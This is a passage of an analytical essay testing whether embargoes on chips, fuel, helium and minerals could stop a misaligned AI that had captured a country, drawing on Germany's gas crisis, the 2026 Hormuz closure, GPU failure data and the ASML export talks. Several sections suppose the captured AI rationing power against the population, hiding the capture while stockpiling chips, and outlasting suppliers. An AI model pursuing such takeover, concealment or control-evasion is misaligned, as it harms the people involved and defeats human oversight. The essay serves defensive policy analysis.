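Many Germans thought this far too hopeful. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on such calculations, and company heads warned that factories would close and force their customers to close too. The economist Tom Krebs put the direct loss at between 3 and 8 per cent. The main question was whether shutting gas-dependent factories near the start of a supply chain, such as makers of basic chemicals, would halt all production further down the chain.

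Germany never imposed the ban, but Russia reduced deliveries from June 2022 and stopped those through its main pipeline, Nord Stream 1, at the end of August. Over the following winter Germans used about a fifth less gas than in earlier years. The economy grew in 2022 and shrank by less than 1 per cent in 2023. *The Power of Substitution* (2023), by Benjamin Moll, Moritz Schularick and Georg Zachmann, found that output from the most energy-intensive industries fell sharply while total industrial output held nearly steady. Moll and Schularick were judging a forecast they had helped make, but the national accounts support the main finding.

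The outcome was an imperfect test of the forecast because the gas stopped about five months later than predicted, which gave Germany a summer to fill its stores, and the winter was mild. More importantly for an embargo, much of the substitution came through trade. Germany bought gas from Norway and LNG from overseas, and its chemical firms bought ammonia abroad instead of making it from costly gas at home. A captured country facing a united coalition could not do either. Germany's experience suggests that losses are low when one supplier leaves and others remain, but it provides little evidence about the effect of losing them all.

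### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

A test closer to chipmaking began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and Iran began to block the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf. About a fifth of the world's LNG and a quarter of its seaborne oil had passed through the strait. Missiles also damaged Ras Laffan in Qatar, the world's largest LNG export terminal. According to The Korea Times' *Korea asks Qatar to prioritize LNG supplies once production, shipping normalize* (2026), Qatar declared force majeure in March, which releases a seller from its contracts when outside events prevent delivery.

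Taiwan seemed badly placed. Tom Miller reported in the French review *Conflits* that LNG had generated 48 per cent of its electricity in 2025 and that a third of the LNG came from Qatar. Taiwan had closed its last nuclear reactor that year. TSMC used about a tenth of the island's electricity. In mid-March, Tom's Hardware's *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week* warned in its headline that the blockade was days from crippling Taiwan's chip industry. The article, which relied on Bloomberg's reporting, said Taiwan held only 11 days of LNG in reserve.

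Taiwan's 11-day LNG reserve was less alarming than it sounded, because it would have run out that quickly only if every LNG shipment had stopped. Miller calculated that the reserve equalled about a month of imports from the Gulf. LNG had generated 48 per cent of Taiwan's electricity and Qatar had supplied a third of that LNG, so Qatari gas had provided about 16 per cent of the island's electricity. Even if Taiwan had replaced none of it, the remaining 84 per cent of its electricity would have been more than eight times what TSMC used.

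Taiwan replaced much of the lost supply. By mid-March the government said it had secured oil and LNG until mid-May and was negotiating with American sellers for June. It could also burn more coal, and Taipei residents told Miller that the air was already worse. Taiwan's economics minister later forecast that the American share of LNG imports would rise from 10 per cent in 2025 to over 20 per cent in 2026, according to UA.News' *US share of Taiwan’s LNG imports to exceed 20% in 2026* (2026).

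Taiwan also began to plan for a longer loss of gas supplies. In October its economics ministry confirmed that the state oil company, CPC, would invest up to $4.4 billion in an Alaskan gas project and buy six million tonnes of LNG a year from it (Focus Taiwan, *CPC to invest up to US$4.4 billion in Alaska LNG project*, 2026). Deliveries would start in 2032 at the earliest, so the project could not help in 2026.

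The Strait of Hormuz has not fully reopened. The United States and Iran signed an agreement on 17 June, and World Oil's *Hormuz reopening gains momentum as tankers resume transit* (2026) described Saudi, Qatari and Emirati cargoes moving again the next day. CPC then expected Qatari gas from early September, according to *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September* (Liu, 2026). But Iran announced a new closure within days, and the truce collapsed in July.

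In late November, some ships were crossing the Strait of Hormuz under heavy threat. Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) reports about 32 crossings a day with American help, compared with an average of 138 ships a day in 2025. The two figures cover different kinds of traffic, so they give only a rough measure of the decline.

Gulf oil exports recovered sooner than the number of ships suggests. In October, Gulf producers exported about 82 per cent of their pre-war crude volume, according to IEA data reported in *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (Schuler, 2026). Gas exports took longer. In September, Qatar extended its LNG force majeure into November and early December for some Asian and European buyers (The National, *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply*, 2026). Its projected LNG exports for November were 3.3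 million tonnes, the most since the war began but about half of a normal month (Rahman, *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began despite disruption*, 2026). South Korea received 1.7 million tonnes of Qatari LNG from January to September, compared with nearly seven million in the whole of 2025.

East Asia's chip industry therefore had to manage for nine months without most of its Qatari gas, though its reserves could have covered only a few weeks.

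### Where chipmakers found helium

A helium shortage looked more dangerous than a fuel shortage, because coal can replace other fuels but not helium. Fabs use helium to cool the back of the wafer, flush out other gases and find leaks in vacuum equipment. Business Today's *China's helium export ban rattles semiconductor supply chain* reports that making a leading-edge processor requires helium in over 30 steps, several of which have no practical substitute for it. According to Miller, helium usually makes up less than 1 per cent of the cost of a finished wafer. Because its elasticity is near zero, a severe shortage could stop production worth far more than the gas.

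Companies separate helium from natural gas, so its supply depends on gas production. Qatar made about a third of the world's helium until 2 March, when it stopped production after an Iranian drone attack on Ras Laffan. According to HK01's *晶片供應中的「無形推手」* (2026), an American chip industry representative told the Senate in 2023 that even a few days' disruption could slow chip factories and that a severe delay could close them.

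Qatar supplied nearly 88 per cent of Taiwan's imports in the customs category covering helium and other rare gases in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). Many reports treat this as a figure for helium alone.

Fabs had some protection when the war began. Miller notes that the world had 15 per cent more helium than it needed at that point, and that ships already at sea kept arriving in East Asia for three or four weeks. TSMC held more than two months of helium and recovered 80 to 90 per cent of what it used at its leading fabs, according to reports collected by TrendForce (2026). Recycled helium substitutes for fresh supply. A fab that raises its recovery rate from 50 to 80 per cent, for example, needs 60 per cent less fresh helium to make the same number of chips.

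After that, the chipmakers changed suppliers. *美氦氣供應躍市場大贏家 已成台日韓最大來源國* (聯合新聞網, 2026) reports an analysis of customs data that Taiwan News attributes to Nikkei Asia. The American share of Taiwan's imports of helium and similar gases rose from under 4 per cent in 2025 to nearly 60 per cent in the first half of 2026, while Qatar's share fell from nearly 88 per cent to about 30 per cent. In South Korea, the American share rose from about 28 to 56 per cent. Because these figures are shares rather than tonnes, part of the change could come from a fall in total imports.

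Miller had expected changing suppliers to be slow. Liquid helium has to stay close to absolute zero in transit, in special containers that may be hard to find. The introduction to his article also warned that approving a new supplier takes months and that shortages were likely if Qatar's exports stayed suspended beyond April. The exports stayed suspended, but the predicted shortage did not stop the big fabs. Morningstar's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* gives much of the credit to long-term contracts with industrial gas suppliers. Air Liquide, a French supplier, agreed to provide high-purity gases to SK Hynix, and Samsung chose the American firm Air Products for one of its Korean plants.

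Other governments made the search harder by limiting helium exports. Russia's restrictions, imposed in April, last until the end of 2027 and cut Asian buyers' quotas to 40 per cent of their 2025 level, according to HK01. China stopped exports without notice on 10 July, according to TrendForce's *China Curbs Helium Exports Amid Global Supply Risks* (2026). The ban had little effect on China's neighbours because China produces under 2 per cent of the world's helium and imports up to 85 per cent of what it uses. That reliance on imports would also expose a captured China to a helium embargo, unless Russia kept selling. A captured United States would not be exposed, since it produces about 40 per cent of the world's supply.

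The war also revealed a less obvious dependence on very pure carbon dioxide, which fabs use to clean wafers. Suppliers collect the gas as a by-product of oil refining, petrochemicals and hydrogen production, so supply fell when the war slowed South Korea's petrochemical plants. In June, CNews' *В Южной Корее заканчивается газ для производства чипов* (2026) reported that Korean chip companies had less than a month's stock. Samsung alone uses up to 2,000 tonnes a month. Chip production had not yet suffered, but Samsung and SK Hynix were struggling to buy more of the gas.

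### Whether any fab cut output

No major chipmaker seems to have announced a production cut due to a lack of fuel or helium. In April TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told investors he expected no near-term effect on operations, citing several suppliers and a safety stock, according to Business Recorder's *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in ‘near term’* (2026). The German chipmaker Infineon told Morningstar's reporters that its production continued as normal. Companies have reasons to reassure investors, but they would struggle to hide a long stoppage at a leading fab from customers.

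TSMC then reported its most profitable quarter ever. From July to September 2026 it earned NT$763.1 billion, 68.7 per cent more than a year before, on revenue that rose 50.9 per cent to NT$1.5 trillion, according to The Straits Times. These results are good evidence that the business was healthy, but they don't measure wafer output. A chipmaker can earn more from the same number of wafers by raising prices or making more expensive chips, and if gas ran short it could prioritise the most profitable AI chips over cheap ones.

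Capacity utilisation, the share of its equipment that a fab keeps busy, is a closer measure of output. Manufacturing Dive reports that TSMC's rate rose in the first quarter, though Huang also said that the war had raised the prices of chemicals and gases. That quarter ended only a month after the war began, before TSMC's two-month stock of helium would have run out. So output probably, but not certainly, held up later in the year too.

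An embargo on an AI-captured Taiwan would differ decisively from the Hormuz crisis because an outside coalition would ask Taiwan's suppliers to stop selling. During the crisis, those outside the Gulf wanted Taiwan's fabs to keep running. American companies sent LNG and helium, gas suppliers honoured their contracts, and even Qatar shipped what it could. The United States and Qatar together provided about 90 per cent of Taiwan's imports of helium and similar gases in the first half of 2026, so these two countries could cut off most of that supply.

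Taiwan would also lose much more of its fuel. Without any imported coal, oil or gas, it would be left with its renewable power stations, which generate a little over a tenth of its usual electricity. That is about as much as TSMC uses, though solar and wind output varies. If TSMC took all of it, homes, other factories and the suppliers TSMC relies on would have almost nothing. The events of 2026 show that an industry can survive the loss of its largest supplier, but not that it could survive if every supplier refused to sell.

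### China's mineral controls

China has used its control of minerals to pressure the countries that buy them, which makes its export controls a closer parallel to an embargo. In July 2023 it announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need a government licence from 1 August. Radar, lasers and some power electronics contain gallium, and optical fibre and infrared lenses contain germanium. China produced about 98 per cent of the world's raw gallium and about 60 per cent of its refined germanium. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal that August, and sales resumed only as officials granted licences.

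In December 2024, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a day after the US tightened its controls on chips. By autumn 2025, germanium cost nearly $5,000 a kilogram outside China, several times its price at the start of 2023.

These prices hurt buyers without stopping much production. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 per cent of its output. Manufacturers use little of either metal, and those that need them most can pay high prices. Because AI processors are mostly silicon, the ban also did little to hinder their production, though data centres use both metals in their optical connections.

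Controls on rare earths had a much faster effect. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and small amounts of two of them, dysprosium and terbium, keep a magnet strong when it gets hot. Electric motors in cars, drones and robots use such magnets. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets that contain them. In May it exported about 1,240 tonnes of rare-earth magnets, roughly three-quarters less than a year earlier. The price of dysprosium in Europe tripled within a month, to about $850 a kilogram.

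Soon afterwards, Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week in May, Suzuki suspended production of its Swift car in Japan, and several European parts makers shut production lines. A car contains only a few dollars' worth of these metals, but carmakers cannot sell it without the motors that use them. The short stoppages fit a low elasticity of substitution, because manufacturers could not redesign the motors or find enough magnets elsewhere within weeks.

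The United States made concessions. In late May 2025 it had told the three leading suppliers of chip design software to stop selling to China, which would have cut off one of the inputs China most needs. It withdrew the restriction in early July, after talks in London at which China agreed to speed up licences for rare earths. It also allowed exports of ethane and aircraft engine parts to resume. Later that month Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked permission for Nvidia to sell its H20 AI chip in China to the agreement on magnets. China's magnet exports had already begun to recover, reaching about 3,200 tonnes in June.

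The same thing happened on a larger scale that autumn. On 9 October 2025 China extended its controls to five more rare earths and claimed authority over foreign goods containing even small amounts of Chinese material. After Trump met President Xi Jinping on 30 October, China suspended the new rules for a year, and soon afterwards it also paused its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The United States in turn halved a 20 per cent tariff imposed over fentanyl and suspended for a year a rule extending its export controls to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Both governments also wanted other things from these deals, including farm sales and lower tariffs, so minerals can't explain every concession. The reversal on design software is the clearest case, because it followed the factory stoppages within weeks.

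Japan had less success getting supplies restored. In January 2026, during a dispute over Japanese statements about Taiwan, China banned exports to Japan of goods with possible military uses. Business Recorder reported that, according to Chinese customs data up to May 2026, China had exported no terbium or dysprosium oxide to Japan since November 2025 and only tiny amounts of yttrium oxide since December. Japan has the largest magnet industry outside China, but it needs Chinese metal to make the magnets.

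The American government cared about idle car plants, but a misaligned AI might accept the loss of its car industry and send the remaining magnets to drones and robots. An embargo could exhaust a captured United States' supply only if China took part, since no other country refines heavy rare earths on a similar scale. Even then, existing motors would keep working because magnets, unlike fuel, last for years. A mineral embargo would therefore mainly limit how many new machines the AI could build.

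A captured China would control most of the world's rare earths but depend on imports for other ores. China imports about four-fifths of its iron ore, chiefly from Australia and Brazil, and most of its copper ore, much of it from Chile and Peru. It could melt down scrap and use metal it already had, but an AI trying to double China's industry would also need a great deal of new steel and copper. Those four countries could slow that growth by withholding ore, even without restricting chips.

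## How long stocks and rationing would last

When an embargo begins, the captured country keeps all the chips, fuel and chemicals already on its soil. Premise 2 of the argument from dependence is that the country would still run out of something vital before the AI reached its aims, however strictly it rationed. Some supplies, such as the very pure carbon dioxide that fabs use, would last only weeks, but the chips that the AI runs on last for years.

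The evidence on this comes from supercomputers, commercial data centres and chip companies in ordinary countries. It applies to a captured country only if the AI maintains the equipment about as well as its current owners do.

### Stocks and flows

A stock is an amount that exists at one moment, such as the chips in a country's data centres. A flow is an amount that arrives or leaves over a period, such as the chips the country imports in a year. An embargo stops the incoming flow but doesn't remove the stock the country already has.

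Power stations burn fuel, so a country can make its reserve last longer by using less. At a fifth of the normal rate, 90 days' supply lasts 450 days. Data centres can keep using the same chips. A few fail each year, and the rest still run at full speed.

Let *C*₀ be the compute stock when the embargo starts, *d* the fraction of chips lost each year, and *F* the number of new chips the country makes at home each year. At any moment the stock grows by *F* and shrinks by *d* times its current size. After *t* years it is:

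*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ · *e*^(−*dt*) + (*F*/*d*)(1 − *e*^(−*dt*))

The first term is what remains of the original chips, and the second is what remains of the chips made since. If the country makes none, the second term is zero. If it makes some, the stock levels off at *F*/*d*. A country can therefore keep its stock at the original size by making *d* · *C*₀ chips a year. If it loses 10 per cent of its chips a year, making a tenth of the original stock each year is enough.

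| Yearly loss rate *d* | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 89% | 82% | 67% |
| 10% | 74% | 61% | 37% |
| 30% | 41% | 22% | 5% |

### How fast AI chips fail

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Tom's Hardware relayed a claim by an unnamed Google architect that heavily used GPUs last one to three years. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced the claim to an anonymous investor's social media post, which seems to quote a paid interview. He also found public claims of longer lifespans. Google has said that some of its own AI chips still run at full load after eight years, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which are GPUs that Nvidia introduced in 2020.

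Cloud companies gain from claiming that their chips last longer, because a longer official life spreads the cost of the chips over more years and raises reported profits. The investor Michael Burry estimated that using lives of two to three years instead could cut the big cloud companies' reported earnings by more than $176 billion over a few years, according to the National Law Review. Counts of chip failures are better evidence of how long chips last than the companies' claims or Burry's.

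The longest record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran for nearly seven years. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of its GPUs, of which 1,127 first failed by losing contact with their computer and 3,093 by a memory error that the hardware could not correct. That is about 22 per cent in total, or an average of 3 or 4 per cent a year, and somewhat more if some of the GPUs were replacements installed partway through. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) notes that both faults often led engineers to replace the GPU. Cooling made a large difference. Goedecke points out that more than 90 per cent of the best-cooled GPUs survived six years.

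Newer chips draw more power and may fail more often. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. In 54 days, faulty GPUs interrupted the work 148 times and faults in their memory 72 times, according to Lockwood. At that pace, about 9 per cent of the chips would cause an interruption each year, but those chips are not necessarily lost. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, followed 1,168 recent GPUs for 855 days and found that a reset or a restart clears many errors. The average machine was available 99.5 per cent of the time, but a big cluster would still need 5 to 20 per cent more GPUs than its work requires to keep running through faults.

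Old chips can also run modern AI models. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, a GPU from 2018, and ran language models on it for a year. They stress-tested the GPUs beforehand, discarded the weak ones and kept about 10 per cent extra as spares. A model of 70 billion parameters was too large for one GPU, so their software split it across many, with as little as one layer on each, and passed the results from one GPU to the next. But with that model, the old chips caused over 40 times the carbon emissions of current ones per word of output, mostly because they used much more electricity.

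Companies retire many chips that still work, so replacement rates are higher than failure rates. *Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability* (2026) assumes that owners replace a GPU every 3.3 years, which gives the 30 per cent loss rate in the table. Fortune (2026) reports an argument that AI hardware stops paying for itself well before the five or six years assumed in company accounts. France's Jean Zay supercomputer is a closer guide for a country under embargo. It runs heavy workloads on its GPUs for five or six years and then lighter ones for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

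A loss rate of 10 per cent a year therefore looks pessimistic for the captured country. Even at that rate, and with no new chips, it would still have about half its compute after seven years.

### Which countries have the chips

Epoch AI, a research institute, measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and says it has grown by a factor of 3.3 each year since 2022.

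According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including Chinese-made chips. An Epoch AI estimate of large clusters alone put China's share at 15 per cent in May 2025. The Chinese figures are less reliable, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats those for clusters as lower bounds because much of China's computing goes unreported. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses shares of about 5 per cent for Europe and 11 per cent for all remaining countries in 2031.

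Epoch AI found that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of that compute is abroad, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can rent many of these systems from anywhere. If an AI captured the United States, it could keep using American-owned data centres in other countries unless those countries cut the network links to them.

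The computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. With steady growth at that rate, chips sold in the last two years make up 84 per cent of all the computing power ever sold (1 − 1/2.5²). Most of the captured country's chips would therefore be nearly new when an embargo began, so few would be close to wearing out. But without new chips, the country would fall behind the rest of the world almost at once.

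### How soon outside states would overtake

For illustration, suppose the world has 100 units of compute. The captured country holds 75 of them, roughly the American share, makes no chips and loses 10 per cent of its stock a year. Outside states hold the other 25, receive every new chip and repair or replace any of their chips that fail.

If outside states add 100 units a year, they overtake the captured country after about half a year, when 25 + 100*t* = 75 · *e*^(−0.1*t*). On the recent trend they would add more, about 150 units in the first year.

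But breaking with the captured country would probably damage chipmaking everywhere. If that country were the United States, for example, ASML would have no light source for new EUV machines, and chip designers elsewhere would lose their main software suppliers. If outside states could add only 20 units a year, they would overtake the captured country after 1.9 years, or 2.2 years if they too lost a tenth of their chips annually.

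| Assumption about the captured country | Overtaken if outside states add 100 units a year | Overtaken if they add 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no chips | 0.5 years | 1.9 years |
| Makes 5 units a year | 0.5 years | 2.2 years |
| Has software twice as efficient as anyone else's | 1.1 years | 3.9 years |
| Doubles its software lead every year | Never | Never |

Software matters more than chip failures in this example. An AI that learned to do the same work with half the computation would in effect double its compute stock. If outside states got the same improvement, their chips would gain equally and the date of overtaking wouldn't change.

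So far, such gains have spread. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, achieved similar results on several benchmarks, mainly through better selection of its training data. OLMo's developer publishes its methods, but a captured country would have strong reason to keep its own secret, and an AI doing its own research might find improvements that nobody outside could reproduce. Planned Obsolescence argues that an AI would eventually exhaust these gains and need more hardware.

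New chips also improve in ways that a count of operations doesn't measure. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6 times, because newer machines have better memory and faster links between chips. Outside states would get those machines, so they might overtake the captured country sooner than the table suggests.

The captured country could also make better use of the chips it already had. According to Epoch AI, the leading AI companies do not use most of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos, place advertisements and serve business customers. An AI that controlled the country could take those chips for its own programme on the first day, which might give it more compute than a year of imports would.

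In this example, the captured country still has 62 units of computing when outside states overtake it at the slower rate. If the AI needs only that much to achieve its aims, the embargo has not stopped it. The overtaking date therefore supports only the weak conclusion, that an embargo would leave the country behind. The date matters most if the AI must win a long contest against the rest of the world.

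Under embargo, a captured China could fall far behind other countries in AI compute while its own stock still grew. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If Nvidia supplies about 60 of the 100 new units a year, Huawei makes at most about two. With a stock of 10 units and a loss rate of 10 per cent, China would lose one unit a year, so its stock would grow slowly as long as Huawei could find memory for the new chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 without foreign memory.

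### Rationing electricity

Data centres need only a small part of a large country's electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that all the world's AI compute draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state uses. The United States generates about 500 gigawatts on average. Even if all that compute were in America and drew 40 gigawatts, it would use 8 per cent of the supply. An AI that didn't care about the population could keep its chips running after the country lost nine-tenths of its power.

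The United States would hardly face such a shortage, since it produces most of its own energy, but South Korea would. It generates about 600 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, with about 190 from nuclear reactors, 60 from renewables and nearly all the rest from imported coal and gas. Samsung and SK Hynix use roughly 35 terawatt-hours a year, and data centres probably use no more than 10. If the AI supplied these first, it would reserve about 45 terawatt-hours for them and leave the rest to other users, who normally consume about 555.

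Suppose an embargo has stopped all fuel imports and the country has burned its coal and gas. Each of its reactors needs new fuel about every 18 months, and their refuelling dates differ. If the country has no fresh nuclear fuel in store, the reactors shut down one after another.

| Months after coal and gas run out | Yearly rate of generation (TWh) | Left for other users (TWh) | Share of their normal use |
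|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 205 | 37% |
| 9 | 155 | 110 | 20% |
| 18 | 60 | 15 | 3% |

The data centres and fabs would have full power throughout, at least on average, though they would need storage at night because solar output varies. Fresh nuclear fuel is compact and easy to store, and even a year's reserve would delay the worst shortages by a year.

Rationing would hurt people the AI depends on long before the point shown in the last row, though. Water pumps, food storage and trains run on electricity, and South Korea also imports nearly all its oil and most of its grain. The AI could give priority to fab engineers and power station crews, but those workers rely on others to grow their food, make their spare parts and mend the roads.

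People disagree about how many humans an AI would need. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra asks whether a few thousand could be enough if millions of robots did the rest. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks tens of millions is more likely, because people do small, awkward jobs all over the economy, such as climbing telephone poles and threading cables through crawl spaces. They were discussing how an AI civilisation might survive in general, not an embargo. If Lee is right, a captured South Korea could not abandon most of its 52 million people without stopping its own fabs. Rationing could go much further if robots can replace those people.

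Ordinary governments have imposed severe rationing. North Korea lost most of its subsidised Soviet oil after 1991, and the famine that followed killed several hundred thousand people by most estimates. The army and the weapons programme carried on, and the country tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. But it received food aid and Chinese oil during those years, which a captured country might not.

### How long fabs would keep running

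Chips already in data centres need only power and repairs, but a fab consumes chemicals, gases and parts every day. The fab stops as soon as it runs out of any input it cannot replace, even if it has plenty of everything else.

| Input | How long it might last |
|---|---|
| Very pure carbon dioxide | Less than a month at South Korean firms in June 2026 |
| Helium | More than two months at TSMC when the Gulf war began |
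| Photoresist | About a year at most, since it spoils even in cold storage |
| EUV mirrors and light-source parts | No public figure; the light source needs frequent attention |
| DUV machines | Many years with servicing |

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how long a leading-edge fab can run without any foreign parts, servicing or chemicals. Two Chinese memory makers provide partial evidence. When the United States cut off Fujian Jinhua in October 2018, the company's American equipment suppliers withdrew their engineers, and its new fab stalled within months, before mass production began. YMTC also lost its American engineers, in October 2022, but its fab was already in full operation, and it kept producing and went on to make more advanced chips. YMTC could still buy chemicals and Japanese equipment, and its type of memory doesn't need EUV machines, so a total embargo would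 be much harsher.

A captured country could also ration a fab's supplies. If the fab makes processors for phones and laptops as well as AI chips, the country could stop making the phone and laptop processors. If AI chips had been taking a third of the wafers, a six-month stock of chemicals would now last 18 months, though the photoresist would spoil before then. The country could also learn to purify its own carbon dioxide, and strip some EUV machines for parts to keep others running.

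On this evidence, a leading-edge fab with ordinary commercial stocks would probably run for a few months, or for about a year with strict rationing. An older fab that uses DUV machines could keep running for years, though with falling output, if the country made its own chemicals. These are rough inferences, and a single missing part could end production sooner.

A shortage of skilled staff would be less of a problem at first, because a captured Taiwan would keep thousands of its own experts and lose mainly visiting ones. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, restarting the fabs might take decades. That scenario would become relevant if Taiwan's own experts fled, refused to work or went hungry.

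Even a few months of production could matter a great deal in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips. If the world's fabs make 100 units of compute a year, six more months of full production would give a captured Taiwan about 50 units, equal to half of the world's existing stock. Outside states would receive almost nothing during that time. But the shortage of South Korean memory would keep Taiwan's total far below 50 units.

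### Stockpiling before anyone notices

All these estimates assume that the country starts with normal stocks. An AI could prepare first, most simply by concealing the capture while the country went on buying chips as usual. If its stock of chips grew at the recent rate, 75 units would become about 187 after one year. Outside states' stocks would grow too, so the country's share wouldn't change. But the AI would have far more computing power for its own plans, and might reach its aims before any shortage could stop it.

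Buying chips faster than usual would be difficult. Cotra notes that AI companies already strain TSMC's capacity. According to Epoch AI, spending on AI equipment is approaching $1 trillion a year. A country that suddenly wanted twice its usual share would have to outbid other buyers, who would notice.

Huawei is the best-known example of hoarding before an embargo. In May 2020 the United States gave the company's suppliers 120 days to finish deliveries of chips made with American technology, and Huawei bought as many as it could. Market researchers found that it had used up its stock of advanced phone processors by late 2022. The stock lasted about two years only because Huawei sold far fewer phones, and its consumer division's sales fell by about half in 2021. An AI that hoarded chips for its own use would keep them instead of selling them in phones, as Huawei did.

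Some goods are much easier to hoard than others. Magnets, metals and nuclear fuel keep for years and take up little space. Liquid helium and LNG slowly boil away, and photoresist spoils, so a country could not build up several years' supply of them in ordinary storage. Fabs are therefore harder to protect by stockpiling than data centres or power stations. EUV machines are too few and too closely tracked to stockpile in secret. Smaller parts would attract less attention, especially since the Gulf war has given ordinary chipmakers good reasons to hold larger reserves.

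## Whether suppliers would cut the country off, and hold together

Premise 3 of the argument from dependence is that the outside states with the vital inputs would stop selling them to the captured country, and would keep refusing until its stocks ran out. Since AI chips last for years, they might have to refuse for years.

No state has embargoed a country because an AI controlled it. The closest evidence comes from American efforts to keep chipmaking machines out of China. Those efforts put the Netherlands in a difficult position because, as Grimberg notes, the United States is its most important security partner and China is one of its most important trading partners.

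### Dependence and leverage

A country depends on a supplier if losing the supply would seriously harm it. The supplier has leverage only if a threat to stop selling would change what the country does. Dependence can exist without leverage, because the country may not believe the threat or may prefer to accept the loss.

The economist Albert Hirschman set out much of the theory in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He argued that trade makes a state more powerful by supplying its economy and army, which he called the supply effect, and by letting it threaten to stop trading, which he called the influence effect. The strength of that threat depends on how unequally the two countries rely on the trade. Nazi Germany was his main example. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's. Ending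 that trade would have ruined many Bulgarian exporters, but most Germans would hardly have noticed.

Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes how the economists Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's ideas by measuring how much power each country could gain from threatening to disrupt trade. They found that China had outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States had less than the size of its economy suggests. Members of a coalition against a captured China might therefore come under heavy pressure to keep trading.

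Hirschman studied pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, look at whole networks. Businesses save money by sending payments, data and goods through a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main example is SWIFT, a messaging system near Brussels that about 11,000 financial institutions used in 2016. The United States and its European allies could use it to isolate a country's banks, as long as they agreed with each other.

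On this theory, a state can use a hub against others only if it has laws and agencies that can make the hub's owner obey. American agencies, for instance, could collect data from internet companies but had no legal means of making them cut other states off. *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025) likewise traces the strategies of the United States, China and the European Union to their constitutions and legal institutions. Farrell and Newman add that if several states each control one of the hubs, they may have to act together. Their theory excludes commodities with many sellers and no shared infrastructure, so it fits EUV machines much better than oil.

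An embargo could work by exhausting the captured country's supplies, even if outside states had no leverage over that country. But leverage over reluctant suppliers would matter a great deal, because the states that wanted an embargo would have to get those suppliers to join, and the AI would use any leverage it had over them to stop them.

### The talks over ASML

From 2022 to 2024 the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop selling China ASML's immersion DUV machines, the best lithography machines after EUV. Dylan's study of these talks, based on interviews with former senior American and Dutch officials, treats ASML as a "most likely" case, the company that should be most able to give a medium-sized state leverage over a great power. If ASML failed to give the Dutch that leverage, that would be evidence against weaker chokepoints too.

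The published piece is a preview of a longer paper and doesn't give the number of interviewees. Dylan coded their answers on points such as whether the Dutch would have acted as soon without American pressure. Former officials may forget their motives or make them sound better than they were, and one negotiation between friendly governments isn't enough to establish how states behave in a crisis.

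| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and asks its allies to match the controls |
| January 2023 | President Biden raises DUV machines with Mark Rutte, the Dutch prime minister; later that month the two sides reach an unpublished deal |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands requires export licences for ASML's most advanced immersion machines |
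| September 2023 | The Dutch government grants licences that let ASML ship to China through January 2024 |
| October 2023 | The United States claims control over less advanced ASML machines bound for advanced Chinese fabs |
| October and November 2023 | ASML ships a reported 37 DUV machines to China |
| January 2024 | The Dutch government revokes licences for two advanced models |

Dutch leverage seems to explain some of these events. The October 2022 controls hurt American toolmakers, especially Lam Research, before any ally had promised to follow. Alan Estevez, a senior official at the US Commerce Department, said allies had wanted to see that America had "skin in the game". The Dutch then took months to act, and ASML kept shipping to China even after they did. China's share of ASML's immersion DUV sales rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2023.

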